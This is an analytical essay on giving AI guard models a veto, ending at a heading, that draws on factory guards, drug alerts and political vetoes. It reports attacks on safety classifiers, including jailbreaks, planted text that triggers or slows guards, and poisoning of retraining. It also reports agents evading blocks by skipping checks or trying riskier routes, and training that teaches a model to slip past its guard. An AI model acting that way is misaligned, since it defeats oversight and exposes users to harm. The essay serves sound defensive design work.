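The software did not brake hard even after the delay, because Uber had designed it to use maximum braking only if that could prevent the collision. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 meters away and needed about 27 meters to stop at the software's braking limit. Braking immediately would not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the speed of impact.

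The delay was one of several failures. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticized Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. The software never recognized the pedestrian as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's system also turned off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The stated reason was incompatibility, not false alarms. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other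 three.

After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving and let its own software brake as hard as permitted to reduce the severity of a collision. It also improved how the software tracked people. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have identified the pedestrian and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Earlier and more accurate detection makes gentle braking possible, so a false alarm does less damage.

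### Machine guards in German factories

Factory machines have guards that keep workers away from moving parts, and some guards stop the machine when a worker opens a door or breaks a beam of light. Workers often disable these guards. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 German workplace safety experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. According to DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, the experts' answers indicated that people had tampered with the guards on at least 37 percent of stationary industrial machines, temporarily or permanently.

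A later survey, from 2020 to 2022, had 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, they estimated on average that safeguards were defeated on 27.2 percent of machines, with the guards permanently disabled on 10 percent. The two surveys asked different groups, so the lower figure does not prove that the practice declined, although 57.3 percent of the later respondents believed it had.

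Workers disabled guards most often when the guards interfered with their work. Of the respondents, 63.3 percent said troubleshooting leads people to disable guards, and about half named setup and repair. These tasks often require someone to watch a machine while it moves. Movable guards such as doors were the guards disabled most often, and 45.4 percent of respondents said people disabled them frequently or permanently. Only 14.9 percent said the same of devices such as light barriers, which workers generally find less of a hindrance.

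Just over half of the respondents reported a case in which a superior knew that a guard had been disabled. In companies that tolerated the practice, the accident rate was 36.8 percent, compared with 17.9 percent in companies that did not. This comparison can't establish that tolerance caused the accidents, since a respondent who has investigated an accident is also more likely to know what the managers knew. The survey also relied on estimates from volunteers recruited at trade fairs and online, rather than on inspections.

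The most useful finding for designers of guard models is that workers need to disable a machine's guard mainly for particular tasks. If the machine has a safe mode for troubleshooting, they have less reason to remove the guard altogether. Similarly, a coding agent could have a mode for repairing a test database, in which it can delete test data but cannot access the production system.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

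Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, for example because of an allergy or a drug interaction. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts. The researchers in those studies judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate.

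A high override rate is therefore not always a sign of carelessness. If a patient has taken a drug for years without a reaction, the doctor is right to ignore an allergy alert for it. But if doctors get used to ignoring false alarms, they may also miss a real one. Five of the reviewed studies looked at harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts: overload, when too many arrive at once, and desensitization, when an alert loses its effect over time. They analyzed more than three years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, including about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

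Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. If that pattern holds across several reminders, two more would cut acceptance by about half. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient that year. But responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results support the overload explanation, though the study was observational and clinicians who receive more reminders may also have more complicated patients. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of drug alerts, so the researchers could learn little about those.

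This suggests that designers should first remove repeated and uninformative alerts. Making an alert look new again would address desensitization but not overload.

#### What happens when doctors can't just click past an alert?

Researchers in Philadelphia tested something much closer to a veto. Their software blocked orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with it. Doctors could override the block only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine reports that the study randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either this "nearly hard stop" or the existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened.

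With the stricter block, doctors did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2 percent of cases, compared with 13.5 percent in the control group. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received necessary drugs too late. The delays did not harm any of them.

The trial shows that making a block hard to bypass can be effective, but that doing so does not stop the system from blocking by mistake. A false alarm wastes a few seconds of a doctor's time if the doctor can dismiss it, but may delay a patient's treatment otherwise.

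### What an agent does after a block

Agents, like users, put pressure on a veto. A blocked agent still has a task to finish, so it usually tries another approach. At OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it receives, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The new approach may be safer, or it may cause the same harm in a different way.

Anthropic's examples show agents responding to a failure by retrying or by trying something worse. In one, a command to release software failed a check, and the agent retried it with an option that skips the check. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website. Claude Code's classifier stopped the second attempt and asked the user what to do. Neither case began with a classifier's veto, but an agent blocked by one faces the same pressure to find another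 way.

Repeated attempts also give the guard model more chances to make a mistake. If it misses 17 percent of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three versions of the same dangerous action has a 43 percent chance of getting at least one through. The real figure is probably lower, because the errors are unlikely to be independent.

OpenAI therefore instructs Codex not to use a workaround to pursue the same outcome after a denial. An instruction can't guarantee that Codex will comply, so the limits on repeated denials in Codex and Claude Code are important.

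A limit on blocks per session, such as Claude Code's limit of 20, is less useful when the guard model blocks too often. If the guard model wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, an agent would reach that limit after about 5,000 harmless actions on average. At 8.5 percent, it would reach the limit after only about 235. The limit would then interrupt ordinary work, and designers would have a reason to raise it, which would also give an agent more attempts at a dangerous action.

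### Training a model against its guard

Developers can also use a guard model during training, by giving the main model a lower reward whenever the guard model blocks its output. This could reduce both wrong blocks and harmful outputs, because the main model learns to avoid outputs that the guard model blocks. But a harmful output that the guard model misses earns the same reward as a harmless one.

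Suppose a model produces 1,000 harmful outputs in a test and the guard model blocks 900 of them. After training, 800 of those 900 become harmless, but the other 100 change into forms that the guard model doesn't recognize. Including the 100 it missed before, 200 harmful outputs now get through, twice as many as before. The guard model blocks none of them, so someone who checked only its records would think the problem had disappeared.

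These numbers are invented, and training could also make the main model safer in ways that the guard model doesn't measure. To find out whether it did, developers need a separate test that isn't used in training, such as a different guard model or human review.

Training can also spread the guard model's mistakes to the main model. If the guard model blocks harmless questions about toxicology, the main model may learn not to answer them. The number of wrong blocks would then fall, but toxicologists would still get no useful answers.

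### When is a strict veto still right?

The main argument for keeping a veto that blocks too often is that some harms are severe enough to make many wrong blocks acceptable. Anthropic used this argument to defend Fable 5's broad biology veto.

The reply holds if people with harmful requests can't avoid the veto or get equally dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose ten in a million requests are harmful, H is 10,000 C, users can't turn off the guard model, and no other product offers the dangerous capability. Attackers then gain nothing by leaving, though harmless users may still leave. Raising detection from 90 to 99 percent blocks 0.9 more harmful requests per million, which is worth 9,000 C. The stricter setting is worthwhile if the added wrong blocks and other losses to legitimate users total less than 9,000 C per million requests.

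The result reverses if harmful requests also move elsewhere and succeed there. With the shares from the first example, the strict guard model stops about 6.9 of the ten harmful requests and the milder one about 8.6. The strict one then allows an extra 16,200 C of harm, before counting its wrong blocks. A higher H widens this difference, so severe harm alone does not justify a strict veto that people can easily avoid.

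A strict veto is easier to justify for a rare biological threat that only the newest models could help someone create than for routine security work that many open models can do. Within biology, it is easier to justify for questions about making a virus more dangerous than for questions about a patient's lab results, where a block is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe.

The case for a strict veto can weaken over time. If Saxe is right that open models are only a few months behind, a company should expect to review a strict veto within months. Once a freely available model can give the same help, most of the benefit of blocking it is gone, but each wrong block still harms legitimate users just as much.

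## Why does veto power make a component a target?

Ordinary users avoid a veto because it interrupts their work. Attackers have a different motive, which is that changing one verdict can change what the whole system does. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability s, success is worth V to the attacker, and the attempt costs K. The attack pays if:

**s × V > K**

How much an attacker gains by fooling a component depends on the component's authority. Fooling a guard model that can only warn gains the attacker little, because the action would have run anyway. If the guard model's approval is the last step before a payment, fooling it can be worth as much as the payment. Giving a guard model a veto therefore makes it a more attractive target, even if its weaknesses stay the same.

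An attacker can have three aims:

- to get past the veto, so that a harmful request or action goes ahead
- to trigger the veto against innocent users, so that their harmless requests fail
- to take control of the veto through its settings, its updates or its supplier, and then do either of these at will

### Triggering the veto against innocent users

Most research on attacks concerns jailbreaks, which get harmful content past a guard. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in 2024) shows that attackers can also exploit a guard's false positives. The paper assumes that an attacker can alter the standard text that a user's software adds to every request, for example through a security flaw in that software.

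In one study, attackers with full access to the guard model Llama Guard 3 made it reject more than 97 percent of harmless requests by adding about 30 harmless-looking characters. Without access to the model's internals, they succeeded between 51 and 87 percent of the time. No version of the attack succeeded more than 16 percent of the time against GPT-4o, a general model that declines requests itself.

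An attacker who can change a user's files could often do something worse, but this attack is attractive because it is hard to notice. The server and the guard model both appear to work normally, and the user sees refusals that look like ordinary false positives.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, found a version of the attack that needs no access to the user's computer. They altered harmless photographs in ways people would be unlikely to notice. Downloading one of these photographs and including it in a request can make the guard model reject the request. The photographs triggered four guard models in 70 to 86 percent of cases, though the researchers needed full access to each model to make the alterations.

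They could also choose which violation the guard model flagged. In tests on two of the guard models, 77 to 81 percent of the altered photographs triggered a flag for the category the researchers had picked, such as violent crime. This could do lasting damage if a company suspends accounts after repeated violations.

The guard models flagged almost none of the unaltered photographs. But *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that Shi and colleagues had removed images and replaced questions that already caused false alarms. The experiment is therefore good evidence that attackers can cause wrong blocks, but not that these guard models rarely block wrongly without an attack.

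### Slowing the guard down

An attacker can also stop a system without changing any verdict. Many agents can't take an action until a guard model has reasoned in writing and approved it. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) showed that text planted in a web page or file can make this reasoning many times longer, which keeps the agent waiting.

In tests on guard models alone, the planted text made eight models write 13 to 63 times as much as usual. Six older methods for making language models run on, which the researchers tried on one of the eight, lengthened its reasoning by no more than 20 percent. The researchers then attacked four kinds of working agent:

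| Agent | Guard | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (OpenHands) | The agent's own model rates each action | 26 times | 36 times |
| Team of agents (LangGraph) | One guard model checks messages between agents | 10 times | 148 times |
| Web browsing (BrowserGym) | A separate guard model checks each action | 28 times | 131 times |
| Desktop (OSWorld) | A guard model makes three checks per action | 14 times | not reported |

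The coding figures measure how much text the model wrote, and the others measure time. The averages for coding agents and teams of agents come from planting the text in the most effective place.

For a coding task with 15 actions, total checking time would rise from about two minutes to nearly an hour. The planted file also stays in the project, so it can slow every developer whose agent reads it later. In the team of agents, one check took more than 12 minutes. When several agents shared a guard model, those with harmless work waited about two minutes behind the one that had read the planted text, and the system completed 23 percent less work.

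The desktop result is weaker evidence of a threat from outsiders. That guard model's developers had trained it to give short verdicts, and it largely resisted the planted text. The researchers got the longer times only by also forcing the model to keep writing past its normal stopping point, which an outside attacker usually can't do.

Zhou and colleagues tested three defenses. A filter that looks for planted instructions put the chance that their text was an attack at less than 0.1 percent. A time limit shortened the delays but led to other failures, described below. The researchers say that replacing the guard with a more capable model did not help, because such models follow the misleading text more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In the web test, the attack slowed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of 7 and the simpler GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 28.

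### Why is a guard tuned only against misses exposed?

A developer who measures only misses won't find out how easily an attacker can cause wrong blocks. Zhang and colleagues tried the same seven versions of their attack on each generation of Llama Guard. The attack's average success rate rose from 76 percent against the first generation to 93 percent against the third. Work on reducing misses may not have caused the increase, but it clearly did not prevent it.

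Setting a low threshold for blocking, to leave a wide safety margin, makes a veto harder to get past but also easier for an attacker to trigger. Suppose a guard model estimates that a harmless request has a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. To get the request blocked, an attacker has to multiply the estimated odds of harm by about 1,000 if the model blocks above 50 percent, but only by about 10 if it blocks above 1 percent.

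Ordinary false-positive rates do not reveal this weakness, because they are measured on requests that nobody has tampered with. Llama Guard 3 had allowed the harmless requests in the experiment before the researchers added their text. Developers therefore need to measure both wrong blocks and misses under attack.

### What does it cost to get past a veto?

No guard has proved fully robust, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. Defenders therefore try to measure K and raise it until most attacks are no longer worth the effort.

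*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A cost of $300 would not deter a criminal who expects to earn $10,000. The tests don't show the most it could cost to break the other two models, and a government might spend far more than the testers did.

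Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance of breaking a model's safeguards in one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, it listed 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 12 attempts on Gemini and 50 on Astra. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and companies can close their accounts, but the calculation shows why a persistent attacker may succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work.

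A bug bounty, a reward for reporting a weakness, is another way to estimate the price. If a company offers $20,000 and skilled researchers report nothing for months, they probably expect the search to cost them more than the reward is worth. The result means less if few people know about the program or the rules exclude the most promising attacks. A bounty also competes with criminal buyers, so a small one attracts mainly people who would have reported the weakness anyway.

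After someone reports a jailbreak, the developer still has to act on it. Gleave argues in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers dispute how serious a finding is, set their own deadlines for fixing it and don't promise to act at all. He says only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he has direct experience of the problem but also an interest in how companies treat outside testers.

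#### Anthropic's severity framework

Developers and governments can argue about a jailbreak's severity partly because they have no shared scale for it. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which scores each one on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | Existing tools can already do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
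| **Breadth** | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| **Ease of weaponization** | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| **Discoverability** | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if a fix will take a long time, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

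Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. When no other tool could find the flaw, a jailbreak that helped someone find it would have been severe. Today it would get level 0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. By the same reasoning, the reported bypass of Fable 5 would score low on capability gain, since less capable models could do the same work.

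In the formula, capability gain and breadth mostly determine V, and ease of weaponization and discoverability mostly determine K. The scale gives companies a reason to pay for confidential reports, because secrecy keeps discoverability low while they work on a fix. But a company benefits when a flaw in its own product gets a low score, so the disputes Gleave describes could continue under the new scale unless someone independent does the scoring.

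The scale also covers only one of an attacker's three aims. A technique that makes Fable 5's classifier reject innocent users' requests would presumably get level 0, because it gives the attacker no new capability. Companies that use this scale to prioritize repairs would need another measure for attacks on availability.

Other companies may adopt something similar. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed its own scale, which resembles CVSS, the standard rating system for software vulnerabilities.

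### Taking control of the veto

An attacker who controls a veto doesn't have to fool it, just as foreign powers that bribed deputies in Poland's old parliament didn't have to win the debate. An attacker may be able to control a guard model's veto without touching the model itself. Lowering its blocking threshold from 1 percent to zero makes it block everything. Raising the threshold to 99.9 percent makes it block almost nothing, and a new exception in its rules can do the same for a single user or command.

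Updates are a harder problem because a guard model has to change as attackers invent new methods. In one approach, called rapid response, the developer takes a new jailbreak that got past the guard model, has a language model write many variations of it, and retrains the guard model on them. According to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic is among the companies that use this approach. With this approach, text written by attackers influences what the guard model learns.

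Huang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker submits jailbreaks designed to corrupt the retraining. They used their own version of the process, built around Llama Guard 4, rather than a company's system. Corrupting 1 percent of the training data was enough for the attack to succeed, and took only 18 submissions because the process multiplies each one.

In one test, the retrained guard model blocked 98 percent of harmless questions about professional law. In another, it blocked 95 percent of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT but fewer than 12 percent of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. An attacker could use this to make one company's product seem unusable. Retraining also produced the opposite error, with the guard model missing up to 96 percent of harmful requests that included a certain innocent-looking phrase.

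Attackers can also reach a component through its supplier. A company that downloads a guard model or buys training data depends on everyone who could have altered it. Screening the data with other guard models helps only partly. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested four guard models on 1,242 corrupted examples meant for training web agents. The strictest missed 372, more than the 225 that were enough to compromise an agent. Two of the others detected none, apparently because the hostile text in the examples also affected the guard models.

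Rules, thresholds, training data and updates therefore need the same protection as the guard model itself. This means limiting who can change them, requiring a second person's approval, recording every change and testing each new version for both kinds of error before it goes live. These precautions slow repairs. If a review adds three days to each update, a newly discovered jailbreak keeps working for three more days. Huang and colleagues suggest that a rapid-response system can't simultaneously adapt quickly, keep working well on harmless requests and resist corrupted data. Their experiments illustrate the conflict but do not prove it is unavoidable.

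Screening submissions takes less time. Huang and colleagues used a language model to check each jailbreak before it entered the process. The model missed about 10 percent of the corrupted submissions and wrongly rejected 3.8 percent of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 submissions instead of 18 to get the same number through, and that many would be easier to notice.

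A stronger defense used a model trained to ignore planted instructions to write the variations. This cut wrong blocks on legal questions from 98 percent to zero. However, the researchers tested it with fixed attacks they wrote by hand, and they expect attackers who adapt to the defense to do better.

### What do the other defenses cost?

#### Keeping hostile text out of view

Chrome's critic and Claude Code's classifier don't receive the web pages and tool results that the agent reads. This protects them from hidden instructions in that content and from text planted to slow them down. But they also lose context, which can lead them to block safe actions or miss harmful ones.

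Running the guard outside the agent's own process is a separate precaution. *Visual Confused Deputy*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate a computer by clicking, treats the agent as untrusted and describes an outside guard that checks each click. A compromised agent can't switch this guard off. However, the guard examines the screenshot and the agent's reasoning, both of which an attacker may have influenced, so someone who controls what is on the screen may still be able to fool it. Because it checks one click at a time, it also can't detect harmful text that the agent types or a series of clicks that is harmful only in combination.

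#### A guard with different weaknesses

An attack that works on the main model may also work on a guard model built from it, but the evidence on how well attacks carry over between models is mixed. Photographs that Shi and colleagues prepared for one guard model triggered the others less than 4 percent of the time. Text that Zhang and colleagues prepared for Llama Guard 3 worked 66 percent of the time on its close relative, Llama Guard 2, but less than 1 percent of the time on GPT-4o. Text that Zhou and colleagues developed on one small open model slowed down models from several companies.

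This is probably because the photographs depend on details of how one model processes images, while the slowdown exploits the detailed safety analysis that all the models write out. Buying a second reasoning model from another company would help against attacks like the photographs but not against the slowdown. A fixed rule or a small classifier that returns only a score doesn't write an analysis, so an attacker has nothing to prolong. If the company adds one, however, it has to maintain two kinds of guard, and the simpler one will understand less of what users mean.

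#### Limiting the time or computing power per check

A time limit prevents one check from taking 12 minutes, but the system must still decide whether to allow the action when time runs out. Zhou and colleagues tried a 30-second limit on ten online shopping tasks, in which a normal check took 1.3 seconds. When the system allowed unchecked actions to run, the agent completed a purchase without a full review. When the system blocked them, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent finished three tasks instead of the usual five. The sample is small, but the results show how attackers can use a time limit to force a system to fail open or fail closed.

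A 30-second limit still allows a check to take 23 times as long as normal. A five-second limit would reduce the delay but cut off more of the difficult cases that need longer analysis. Designers can also give each agent its own share of the guard's capacity, so that one planted document delays only the agent that read it. This leaves some capacity idle when other agents could have used it.

#### Watching the block rate

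A sudden rise in blocks may mean that someone is triggering the veto, and a sudden fall may mean that someone has disabled it. Zhang and colleagues advise users who see many failed requests to check the whole process by hand. This takes staff time, and most alerts will have innocent causes, such as a news story that prompts many people to ask about the same virus.

The overall block rate can also hide a narrow attack. Suppose a guard model normally blocks 500 requests in a million, and an attacker makes it block 98 percent of requests that mention one small company. If 100 requests in a million mention the company, the number blocked rises only to about 600, which ordinary changes in traffic could explain. Monitoring by topic would reveal the attack, but with thousands of topics, some will show large changes by chance every day.

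Attackers are not always this precise. When Huang and colleagues targeted individual subjects, the guard model also wrongly blocked an average of 4.7 percent of questions in other subjects. A company that normally blocks 0.05 percent of requests would notice that immediately and could return to the previous version if it had kept a copy.

#### A second layer

Anthropic combines its classifiers with limits on who has access, safety training for the main model and monitoring after the fact. If an attacker gets past the classifiers, the main model may still refuse, or the company may find the misuse later and close the account. The monitoring can't undo harm already done, and it requires the company to keep and examine users' conversations.

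If the second layer also has a veto, it adds its own mistaken blocks and can make a slowdown worse. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the desktop guard ran three checks on each action, but all three read the same text, so one planted document could affect every check.

### Does spreading authority lower the risk?

The answer depends on the attacker's aim and on how many objections the system needs before it blocks. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of making any one guard model give the wrong verdict, and that success against one does not make success against another more likely:

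| Rule for blocking | Attacker gets past | Attacker triggers a wrong block |
|---|---|---|
| One guard model alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three objects | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three object | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three object | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Giving three guard models a veto each makes the system much harder to get past, because an attacker has to fool all three. But it nearly triples the chance of triggering a wrong block, since any one of them can block alone. An attacker who takes control of just one can also stop the system. Requiring two objections before a block lowers both risks.

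A two-of-three rule also protects against delays. If two guard models agree, the system can act without waiting for a third that is stuck. If each has a veto, the system needs approval from all three, so stalling any one of them keeps it from acting.

As with ordinary errors, these benefits disappear if one attack works on all three guard models. They also disappear if all three receive their rules and updates through the same channel, because an attacker then needs to compromise only that channel. Separate channels cost more to run and protect, and each gives attackers another way to take control of a vote.

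Voting does not suit guard models that check for different harms, but designers can limit what each model can veto. Suppose control of a single guard model is worth $100,000 to an attacker, and an attack costs $3,000 and has a 10 percent chance of success. The expected return is $10,000, so the attack is profitable. If ten separate guard models each control a tenth of that value, the expected return from attacking one falls to $1,000, and the attack is no longer profitable unless the same method works on several of them.

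## How can a veto be limited, appealed or overruled?

Limiting each guard model's veto to one kind of harm reduces the damage from its mistakes as well as from attacks. Over the centuries, political institutions have tried several other ways to restrain a veto without abolishing it.

### The cost of requiring agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. They compared two costs. One is the harm that a decision does to people who opposed it. This falls as the rule requires more agreement, and reaches zero under unanimity because anyone who expects to lose can refuse. The other is the time and effort of reaching a decision. This cost rises with the number who must agree, and it rises steeply near unanimity because the last few holdouts can demand a high price for their consent.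 The best rule minimizes the sum:

**total cost = harm to dissenters + cost of deciding**

Suppose ten neighbors share a building and k of them must agree to a change. The expected harm to the others is 10 × (10 − k), and the effort of deciding is k². Harm and effort then total 75 if five votes are required, compared with 100 for unanimity. If the harm doubles, the total for five votes rises to 125, and unanimity, still at 100, has the lowest total of any rule. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that majority rule has no special status and that a group should require more agreement for decisions that can hurt its members badly.

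In an AI system, harmful actions that go unblocked correspond to the harm done to dissenters, while wrong blocks and delays are part of the burden of deciding. The argument therefore supports giving one component a veto over deleting a production database, but not over renaming a file.

The political scientist Douglas Rae objected in 1975 that unanimity protects people from harmful decisions but not from harmful inaction. If a factory already pollutes a town, a unanimity rule lets its owner veto the cleanup. A guard model's veto has the same bias toward inaction, because a patient who is refused an answer about a lab result can't veto the refusal.

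### Why more veto players mean less change

In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Adding a veto player either rules out some changes or makes no difference.

How much vetoes limit change depends on how far apart the veto players' preferences are, as well as on the number of players. Suppose the tax rate is 30 percent and each party with a veto accepts any rate at least as close to its ideal as the current one. A party whose ideal is 20 percent accepts anything from 10 to 30, and a party whose ideal is 26 percent accepts anything from 22 to 30, so together they can agree on any rate from 22 to 30. Giving a veto to a third party whose ideal is 23 percent doesn't narrow that range, because it accepts all of those rates. But a party whose ideal is 35 percent accepts only rates from 30 to 40, so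 if it also has a veto, the tax stays at 30.

This applies most directly to the people who set a guard model's rules. If the safety, legal and security teams must all approve a looser threshold, a classifier that blocks too much will keep doing so until all three agree to change it. If each team can also tighten the threshold by itself, the system will tend to become stricter over time, even if no team wanted it that strict.

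### The liberum veto

The parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, the Sejm, gave every deputy a veto. In 1652, a deputy named Władysław Siciński refused to let a session continue past its time limit, and the other deputies accepted that the session had failed. The Sejm treated all the laws of a session as one package, so an objection to any one of them blocked them all. In 1688, a session collapsed before the deputies had chosen a speaker. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws.

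The liberum veto made it cheap to block a law by bribery. In a chamber of 180 deputies, a briber would have needed up to 91 votes to pass a law under majority rule, but only one deputy to block a law under the liberum veto. If each deputy had an independent 1 percent chance of being open to bribery, there was an 84 percent chance that at least one was. Russia, Prussia, France and Austria all paid deputies at various times. Russia and Prussia also agreed by treaty to preserve the rule because it kept their neighbor weak.

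Nobles who needed a decision could form a confederation, a legal association whose assemblies decided by majority. This worked, but it meant the country could act only by setting aside its ordinary procedure. Developers do something similar when they start coding sessions with permission checks turned off.

Andrzej Maksymilian Fredro, who presided over the 1652 session, defended the veto as a way for a wise minority to restrain a foolish majority. Others valued it as protection against the king, who could win over a majority by handing out offices but could not buy every deputy. The veto did make it hard to get a bad law passed through bribery, but its critics were also right that bribery could easily defeat a good one.

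Polish nobles asked Jean-Jacques Rousseau for advice around 1770. He wanted to keep the veto but restrict it to fundamental laws. He also proposed that a tribunal later judge any deputy who used it alone, and either condemn the deputy to death or award him public honors for life. The Sejm had already narrowed the veto in 1768, when it allowed majority votes on economic matters.

The Sejm that began in 1788 met as a confederation from the start, so no single deputy could stop it. On May 3, 1791, it adopted a constitution that abolished both the liberum veto and confederations. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 the neighboring powers had divided the whole country among themselves. The veto was probably not the only cause, because those neighbors had large armies and could have interfered in other ways.

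### Vetoes that others can answer

An American president who vetoes a bill must return it to Congress with a statement of objections, and two thirds of each house can then pass it anyway. If all 100 senators vote, the president needs at least 34 supporters in the Senate, or more than a third of the House, for the veto to stand. Congress has overridden about 7 percent of the vetoes returned to it. If the president neither signs nor returns a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law unless Congress has adjourned, so the American system usually fails open.

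Britain's House of Lords can usually only delay bills. Since 1949, the House of Commons has been able to pass most bills without the Lords' consent after about a year, and bills on taxes and spending after a month. But the Lords keep a full veto over any bill to extend a Parliament beyond five years, because otherwise a majority in the Commons could postpone the election that might remove it.

In the United Nations Security Council, nobody can override a permanent member's veto. The founders accepted this in 1945 because the great powers would not have joined without it, and because enforcing a decision against one of them could have meant war. On April 26, 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted a rule that it will meet to debate each veto within ten working days. The debate cannot reverse the veto, and permanent members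 still use theirs, so the rule mainly makes them hear and answer objections in public.

These institutions made five choices that designers of AI systems also face:

| Choice | Political example | Counterpart in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | The Lords can block a bill that postpones elections, but few others | Absolute blocks for a few actions, softer ones for the rest |
| **Duration** | The Lords can delay most bills for about a year | A waiting period before a deletion takes effect |
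| **Reasons** | The president must state objections | The guard names the rule it applied |
| **Override** | Two thirds of each house can pass the bill anyway | An explicit instruction, or an exemption for a verified user |
| **Review** | The General Assembly debates each Security Council veto | Logs of blocks, and appeals to the company's staff |

### Hard and soft blocks in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode gives its classifier an absolute veto over some actions and a conditional one over others. Anthropic describes the order in which the rules apply:

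1. A company's administrators can forbid particular commands. These bans take effect before the classifier sees the action, and nothing overrides them.
2. The classifier blocks anything covered by a hard deny, whatever the user has asked for. The one built-in hard deny forbids data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination.
3. It also blocks anything covered by a soft deny, such as releasing software to customers or overwriting a project's shared history, unless an exception applies.
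4. The exception can be a written rule or the user's own request, but the request has to describe the exact action. "Clean up the repo" does not permit the agent to overwrite shared history, while "force-push this branch" does.

A hard deny restricts the agent but not the owner of the data. According to Anthropic, users who want to send a file outside the company can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This takes more effort than typing "yes", and an instruction that an attacker plants in a web page cannot take either step for them.

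A developer cannot delete a company's soft deny but can cancel it by adding an exception. Anthropic therefore describes the combined rules as "not a hard policy boundary" and tells companies that need one to use the outright bans.

Users can also remove a built-in hard deny by accident. A new list of hard denies replaces the built-in rule unless the user includes a marker that keeps it. Someone who adds a ban on deleting backups but omits the marker could therefore remove the ban on sending out secrets. A safer design would require a separate, deliberate step to remove a hard deny.

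Many wrong blocks can be fixed without an override. At first, the classifier treats only the current project and its online copy as trusted, so it blocks uploads to the company's other projects as if they were outside the company. Adding the company's own addresses to a list of trusted destinations fixes this without weakening any rule. Repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean that its address is missing from the list.

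#### How long should an exemption last?

Claude Code offers exemptions of different lengths. A user can approve one action by requesting it explicitly, while a written exception lasts until someone deletes it. The longer an exemption lasts, the more likely it is to cover an action that its author never considered. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is more like the Lords' power to delay bills. An owner can still delete a database, but the delay leaves time to discover that an agent made the request by mistake.

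A block can also last too long. When one of Anthropic's apps moves a conversation to a weaker model, that model stays selected for the rest of the conversation. The user can switch back, but the flagged request is still in the conversation and may trigger the same check again, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains. Editing that request often solves the problem.

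### Handing the decision to a person

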